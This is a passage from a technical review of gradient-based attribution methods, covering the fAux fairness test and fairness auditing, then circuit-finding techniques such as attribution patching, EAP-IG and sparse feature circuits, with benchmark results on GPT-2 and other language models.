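The paper also doesn't say whether the scores include the displacement. The derivation requires slopes, which suggests the path-averaged gradient, but the text refers to integrated gradients, which include the displacement. With several features, the two can differ considerably. For path-averaged gradients of (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.2), the score is 0.65. If the features are 1 and 3 units away from the baseline, multiplying by these displacements raises the score to 1.25. Including the displacement removes the dependence on units, but it also zeroes the contribution of any feature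 that equals its baseline value. Anyone reproducing the test has to make these choices again.

### How well the test works

To measure accuracy, Castiglione and colleagues needed data in which they knew who had suffered discrimination. They merged pairs of real datasets, using the labels of one as the outcome and the labels of the other as the protected attribute. A bias level between 0 and 1 set how strongly the two sets of labels were linked. Generative models then produced two versions of each record, with different protected attributes. A record counted as a case of discrimination if the audited model's outputs for its two versions differed by more than a threshold.

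The harder datasets were built by merging features with an outer product, which multiplies every feature from one dataset by every feature from the other. The table gives the average precision, which is 1 if the test ranks all cases of discrimination above all other records.

| Source of protected attribute / outcome | Bias level | Raw gradients | Normalised gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
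| magic / backache | 0.5 | 0.332 | 0.876 | 0.717 |
| magic / backache | 1 | 0.311 | 0.978 | 0.937 |
| australian / credit | 0.5 | 0.615 | 0.815 | 0.886 |
| australian / credit | 1 | 0.564 | 0.910 | 0.979 |

Both variants clearly beat raw gradients on all four datasets. Normalising does better on the first two and integrated gradients on the last two, and their averages are almost the same, at 0.895 and 0.880. Normalising alone therefore gives most of the improvement, and it needs only one gradient from each model. Castiglione and colleagues didn't test normalised path-averaged gradients, so it's unclear whether combining the two would do better than either.

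In the experiments, integrated gradients became the more reliable choice as the auxiliary model got less accurate. The scores in the table fit this, since a simple classifier predicting the protected attribute scored 0.987 on the magic data and 0.721 on the australian data. But with only two pairs of datasets, some other difference between them could explain the pattern.

When the merged data placed the two sets of features side by side, all three versions scored at least 0.937. The choice of gradient therefore matters mainly when information about the protected attribute is mixed into every feature. With raw gradients, fAux scored lower on all four outer-product datasets than an older test that weights features using a linear auxiliary model, although the paper states that all versions of fAux beat that test by a large margin.

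For real data, nobody knows which individuals a model has treated unfairly, so Castiglione and colleagues checked how well each version ranked the features by their association with a protected attribute. On census data, a Chicago police dataset and bank marketing data, integrated gradients scored highest, with 0.896, 0.958 and 0.814, compared with 0.802, 0.796 and 0.798 for raw gradients. Because this ranking uses only the auxiliary model, it identifies likely proxies in the data but can't show whether the audited model uses them.

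*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) applies a related idea to images. It compares how three models rank image regions by attribution and statistically tests the correlations between these rankings, which helps to detect a shortcut and locate it.

### When fAux fails

The test was less reliable at bias levels of 0.5 or below, and at 0.25 or below it was sometimes no better than guessing, so a low score doesn't rule out mild discrimination. The test also did worse when the audited model had extremely large gradients.

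A weak auxiliary model is another problem, because it is hard to tell why it is weak. The features may contain little information about the protected attribute, in which case there is little to find, or the model itself may be bad. An audit should report the auxiliary model's accuracy and try more than one architecture. Training the model also requires data on the protected attribute, which regulations may prevent a company from collecting.

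A high fAux score, even when correct, doesn't establish that a model's treatment is unfair. Women in the census data work fewer hours per week on average than men, and Castiglione and colleagues consider it fair to use hours worked to predict income. fAux still flags such a feature, so a person has to judge whether its use is legitimate. If the outcomes in the data are themselves biased, a model may need the protected attribute to correct for the bias, and fAux would penalise it for doing so.

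Finally, the original score covers only a small neighbourhood of the input. If the input is far from the decision boundary, the output may hardly change within that neighbourhood, even if a full change of group would affect it. Castiglione and colleagues suggest taking a series of small steps in future work.

### Other evidence an audit needs

A developer can make an unfair model look fair under an attribution audit, as Popoola and Sheppard's survey describes. Chance can also affect the result. *The Attribution Impossibility* gives a SHAP example in which retraining a model with a different random seed could move postcode from third to eighth place in a ranking of features, so two auditors might disagree about whether the model relies on a proxy for race. Averaging over several trained models, the remedy mentioned earlier, suits an audit of a training procedure. But the retrained models may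 really use different features, so an audit of a deployed model also has to test that model itself.

A model's decisions are the most direct evidence of unfair treatment. American regulators use the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. New York City requires an annual independent audit of automated hiring tools that reports such rates. These figures show a disparity, but not which decisions caused it.

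To find those decisions, an auditor can change the protected attribute and its known proxies and run the model again. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) compared this method with attributions on census data, treating a high income as selection for a job. The share of attribution on protected features had an AUC of 0.265 for predicting which decisions would flip, much worse than chance. The size of the score change after resetting those features had an AUC of 0.963. This advantage is partly due to the test itself, since the same resetting defined which decisions counted as flipped.

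The attribution share does badly because it ignores the threshold. Suppose applicants need 50 points to be accepted. One has 20, and protected features account for 6 of the 10 points of attribution, all negative. Removing their effect gives 26 points, which is still a rejection. Another has 48, and protected features account for only 3 of the 30 points of attribution, also negative. Removing their effect gives 51, so the decision changes. Barach also found that correcting the flagged decisions didn't bring the groups to legal parity, because the features he treated as merit still carried information about the protected attributes.

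Paired applications are another way to test for unfair treatment without attributions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave fourteen language models more than 24,000 paired postings each. Models from 2024 onwards showed either no racial gap or a gap of up to 3.01 percentage points in favour of Black applicants, reversing the pattern in an older generation of models. An auditor who looked only for disadvantage to Black applicants would have missed the gap in their favour.

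Outcome tests can miss problems too. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that a model can look acceptable on every reported characteristic while harming a subgroup. For example, suppose four equally large groups apply for loans, and a model approves 40% of Black women and of white men but 60% of white women and of Black men. The approval rate is 50% for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants, so the difference appears only when the results are broken down by sex and race together.

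Testing on data from other hospitals can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a COVID-19 model could rely on either without losing accuracy. They recommend that datasets routinely include details of the patients, hospitals and image processing. The list of sources alone would have been a warning about the COVID-19 network, because every positive image came from one collection and every negative image from another.

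## Measuring the role of components inside a language model

Researchers who study how language models work want to know which internal parts produce a given behaviour, such as choosing "are" after a plural subject. They usually examine attention heads, which move information between words, and MLPs, which process each word position separately. For every prompt, each component outputs a vector of numbers, called its activation, which feeds into later components.

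Integrated gradients can treat activations as the input features and the rest of the network as the model. Dhamdhere and others did this in 2018 with conductance, which Lundstrom and colleagues describe as accumulating the gradient flow through a neuron. In language models, the baseline is usually the activation on a contrasting prompt. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) pairs "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet" and measures the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs. Because the prompts differ only in the subject's number, the comparison leaves out whatever both require, such as recognising that a verb should come next.

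### Activation patching and its fast estimate

The direct test of a component is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on the original prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the contrasting prompt, lets the later layers recompute, and records the change in the output. If a is the original activation, a′ the contrasting one and M the output measure, then

effect = M(a′) − M(a)

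This needs a separate run for every component. Testing edges, the connections from one component's output to another's input, takes even more runs. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, has 32,491 edges.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced, estimates the effect as the change in the activation times the raw gradient:

estimate = (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a, with the slope taken at a

One backward pass gives the slopes for all components, so estimating every component's effect takes two forward passes and one backward pass. But saturation causes the same problem as it does for pixels. If the output is M(a) = sigmoid(10a − 5), and the activation a is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one, patching lowers the output from 0.993 to 0.007, an effect of −0.987. The slope at a = 1 is 0.066, so the estimate is −0.066, about a fifteenth of the true effect. Averaging the slopes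 at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 gives an estimate of −0.980.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found a similar underestimate in GPT-2. The prompts were sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". One attention head that detects repeated words had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would have missed it.

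By completeness, the path-averaged gradient for a single component times the displacement exactly equals the effect of patching that component. This equality is a poor reason to use averaging, because ten path points require ten forward and ten backward passes per head, while patching the head directly takes one forward pass. Averaging saves computation only if each pass provides gradients for many components at once.

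### Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients

Hanna and colleagues achieve this by moving the whole prompt instead of one activation. Their method, EAP-IG, extends edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies the raw-gradient estimate to edges. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record every component's output.
2. Mix the two prompts' word embeddings in m different proportions, ending with the original prompt. Run the model on each mixture and compute the gradient of the loss at every component's input. The loss can be the output measure with its sign reversed.
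3. For each edge, average the gradients at the receiving component and take the dot product with the change in the sending component's output.
4. Build a circuit, a small set of edges meant to reproduce the behaviour. Start from the model's output and repeatedly add the edge with the largest score, ignoring sign, among those that lead into a component already included.
5. Remove any components left without an incoming or outgoing edge, then test the circuit.

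Written out, the score of the edge from u to v is

score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) × Σₖ ∂L/∂zᵥ, for k = 1, …, m

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the sending component's outputs on the two prompts and the slopes come from the mixtures e′ + (k/m)(e − e′) of the embeddings. With m = 1, this is EAP. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which in theory makes it five times as slow. In Zhang and Wang's timings for GPT-2 with 100 examples, it took 4.9 seconds, compared with 1.6 for EAP.

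EAP-IG also works when the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for which EAP fails completely. This divergence measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those on the original prompt. On the original prompt it is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero. EAP-IG avoids this because it uses gradients at the mixed prompts, which are not zero.

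A drawback of moving everything together is that the activations inside the network don't generally follow straight lines when the embeddings do, so completeness can fail. Suppose a hidden unit computes y = x², the output is y², and x moves from 0 to 1. The output rises by 1, entirely through y, so y should score 1. But its score is only 2/3, because y changes by 1 and the output's slope with respect to y, 2y = 2x², averages 2/3 along the path. Conductance gives the correct 1 because it weights the slope at each point by how fast y is changing there. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit that includes several of these methods so that users can cross-check circuits, describes the integrated-gradients score as satisfying completeness, but Hanna and colleagues' version doesn't guarantee it.

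### How faithful the circuits are

A circuit is faithful if the model still behaves the same when every edge outside it carries its value from the contrasting prompt. Hanna and colleagues measure this as

faithfulness = (circuit − contrast) / (original − contrast)

where the three terms are the output measure for the circuit, for the full model on the contrasting prompt and for the full model on the original prompt. In the "Mary and John" task, the full model's logit for "Mary" exceeds that for "John" by 3.80 on the original prompts and by 0.03 on the contrasting ones. A circuit with a difference of 3.00 would therefore have a faithfulness of 0.79.

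They compared the methods on six tasks with GPT-2 small.

| Task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's name | "…John gave a bottle of milk to" → "Mary" | Both methods level off at about 0.6, while exact patching quickly exceeds 0.8 |
| Gender stereotypes | "The nurse said that" → "she" | Both exceed 0.8 but trail exact patching for circuits of up to 500 edges |
| Later year | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" → 42 or more | EAP-IG about 0.1 higher for small circuits |
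| Country | "Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania" | EAP-IG at least 0.2 higher at every size |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | EAP's circuits fail completely below 1,000 edges |
| Category | "diamonds, and other" → "gems" | With 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence reaches 1 and EAP about 0.5 |

In the verb task, EAP gave too little weight to the edge from the word embeddings to the first MLP, which the behaviour depends on. As a result, many of the attention heads it selected had no input, and removing them left its 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty. EAP-IG also did at least as well as EAP on two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B.

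The category result calls for some caution because circuits from exact patching didn't reach 1 either. Hanna and colleagues suggest that EAP-IG's circuit may perform so well because it omits components that work against the correct answer.

EAP-IG did better than EAP mainly in ranking the 50 or so most important edges, which matter most for a small circuit. Its scores correlated better with the true patching effects, at above 0.8 on every task, but its ranking of all the edges was less accurate than EAP's. Surprisingly, then, its advantage doesn't come from consistently smaller errors in estimating the effects.

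The full path may not be necessary either. Averaging only the gradients on the original and contrasting prompts did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except verb agreement, so much of the gain seems to come from including the gradient on the contrasting prompt. This shortcut would miss the sigmoid unit above, because the unit is flat at both ends.

### Circuits made of interpretable features

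Heads and MLPs often serve several purposes, which makes circuits of them hard to interpret. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) therefore splits activations into finer features using sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. People often find these directions easier to interpret than individual neurons.

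Marks and colleagues estimate a feature's effect by averaging gradients at ten points between its activations on the two prompts. Unlike EAP-IG, this method moves the activation itself in a straight line, so it gives the correct value of 1 in the y² example. But features in successive layers need separate runs, so the amount of computation grows with both depth and the number of points. In Hanna and colleagues' tests with heads and MLPs, this method was slower than EAP-IG and about as faithful.

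Attribution patching was already accurate for most features, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream (the running sum to which each layer adds its output). Path averaging improved those estimates significantly. These activations have the most layers after them, so they have the most opportunity for saturation. For verb agreement in Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes, including the autoencoders' error terms, explained most of the behaviour, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half of it.

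Marks and colleagues then used the method to repair a classifier meant to distinguish professors from nurses. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. They used a baseline of zero because there was no contrasting prompt. A person inspected the features with large effects and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and accuracy for the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Retraining the classifier afterwards raised these figures to 93.1% and 89.0%. The experiment shows that the features are useful, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of path averaging.

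### What the benchmarks show

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in models, measure faithfulness for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They then compute two scores:

- CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher scores reward components that help the model do the task.
- CMD is the area between that curve and 1. Lower scores mean that the circuits behave more like the full model.

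If a circuit's faithfulness were 2 at every size, its CPR would be 2, which looks excellent, but its CMD would be 1, worse than the score of around 0.7 for random circuits. A CPR well above 1 means the circuits outperform the full model, probably because they omit parts that suppress the behaviour.

The table shows results on hidden test data from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark.

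| Task | Model | CPR, EAP | CPR, EAP-IG | CMD, EAP | CMD, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's name | GPT-2 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| | Qwen-2.5 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| | Gemma-2 | 1.29 | 3.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| | Llama-3.1 | 0.85 | 2.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen-2.5 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| | Gemma-2 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
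| | Llama-3.1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Science, easy | Gemma-2 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| | Llama-3.1 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Science, hard | Llama-3.1 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

EAP-IG has the higher CPR in all eleven cases, by margins from 5% to a factor of six. Its CMD is better in four cases, equal in four and worse in three. Path averaging is therefore consistently better at finding components that promote a behaviour, but not at reproducing the full model.

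Small differences in CMD may not be reliable. When Zhang and Wang ran the benchmark on its public test data, EAP-IG had a worse CMD than EAP on all three Gemma tasks, including two where it has the better CMD in the table.

The version that moves activations instead of embeddings had a lower CPR than EAP in four of the eleven cases. However, it was the best at identifying the correct edges in a model trained to contain a known circuit. It scored 0.81, compared with 0.73 for EAP and 0.71 for EAP-IG, where 0.5 is chance. Exact patching scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples for exact patching because it is so slow, and that testing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together. They found that EAP-IG was the best method on average, though several others scored nearly as well.

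Most of the strongest competition entries built on it. One team averaged EAP's scores with those of both path-averaged versions and a method that learns which edges to prune. This combination had the highest CPR on all three model–task pairs it was tested on. Another team discarded edges whose scores were positive in some samples of prompts and negative in others, which helps when the goal is to find a circuit for a whole task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that most of these methods were developed and evaluated for that purpose, rather than for explaining the model's response to a single prompt.

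### Correcting the estimate in other ways

Zhang and Wang compared estimates with exact patching for individual heads, moving one head at a time through ten points on the path. They measured error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Path averaging reduced this error in all nine model–task combinations where they tried it, but by very different amounts.

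| Task | Model | Raw gradient | Path average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's name | GPT-2 | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| | Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 17.3% |
| Recalling a fact | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 40.6% |
| | Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 63.9% |

The large remaining errors are odd, because completeness implies that they should vanish with enough steps. For Pythia-410M on the name task, the error was higher with 35 steps, at 18.5%, than with 10. The study may therefore have computed the integral and the exact patching measurement in slightly different ways, and these figures may understate how accurately path averaging can estimate a single head's effect.

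Their own alternative uses the curvature at the original prompt, which is how quickly the slope changes there. For the sigmoid unit, this improves the estimate from −0.066 to −0.394, still well short of −0.987. Repeating the correction at several points along the path works better. With five points, it matched the ten-step path average on seven of the nine combinations and beat it on two, using the same number of backward passes. On the MIB benchmark, it beat EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD in five of six cases. But it scored each edge in isolation, so the two methods may not have used equal compute.

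In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) keep the raw-gradient estimate and patch a small sample of components exactly. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and the errors on a single prompt tended to have the same sign. They can therefore use the median error in the sample to correct the estimates for the other components. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26% compared with spending the same time patching only the components with the largest estimates.

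They also warn that accurate effects for single components don't ensure a faithful circuit. If two heads are redundant, patching only one may change nothing, as with the photograph that had a watermark in two corners. The whole circuit still needs a direct test, whatever method produces the scores.

### Attribution between layers

A related problem is measuring how strongly features in one layer influence those in the next, across all kinds of text rather than in one task. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a forum post by an AI safety organisation, argues that integrated gradients is "a decent attribution method" for this. It starts from the axioms that lead to path methods (with the gap described earlier) and adds a requirement for hidden layers. The axes used to describe an activation vector are largely arbitrary, so a researcher may rotate them. If one axis then points along the activation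 vector, the component along that axis should get all the credit.

A straight path meets this requirement. For example, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an activation of (1, 1), rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one coordinate, u, along the activation and another, v, at right angles to it. Along the straight path, v stays at 0, so it gets no credit. If the path instead changes the first original component before the second, v rises and then falls back to 0. For the function u × v, v then gets a credit of −½, even though it is 0 at both ends of the path.

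The requirement treats it as desirable that an activation equal to its baseline gets no attribution, though the same property hides black pixels when the baseline is black. This is desirable only if the baseline is meaningful, and Apollo Research doesn't have a principled way to choose one. Zero is the simplest choice, but a layer that applies a sigmoid turns 0 into ½, so the attributions no longer sum to the next layer's activation. The average over the data has a similar problem. If an activation is −1 or 1 equally often, its average is 0. ReLU turns 0 into 0, but its average output is ½.

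A contrasting prompt avoids this inconsistency because its activations in one layer produce those in the next. But it requires a specific behaviour to study, and the choice of prompt determines what is measured. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the contrasting prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name.

Readers of the post raised more basic objections. One doubted that completeness is worth having and saw no reason to care about slopes at the baseline. Another asked why use integrated gradients when replacing a value directly is faster. Direct replacement is faster for a single connection, but Apollo Research replied that measuring the effect on the loss through every connection between two layers of 1,000 features would take a million forward passes, while ten-step integrated gradients would need about 10,000 forward and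 backward passes. But if the aim is only to measure effects on the next layer's values, 1,000 replacements are enough, because each run shows how all of those values change.
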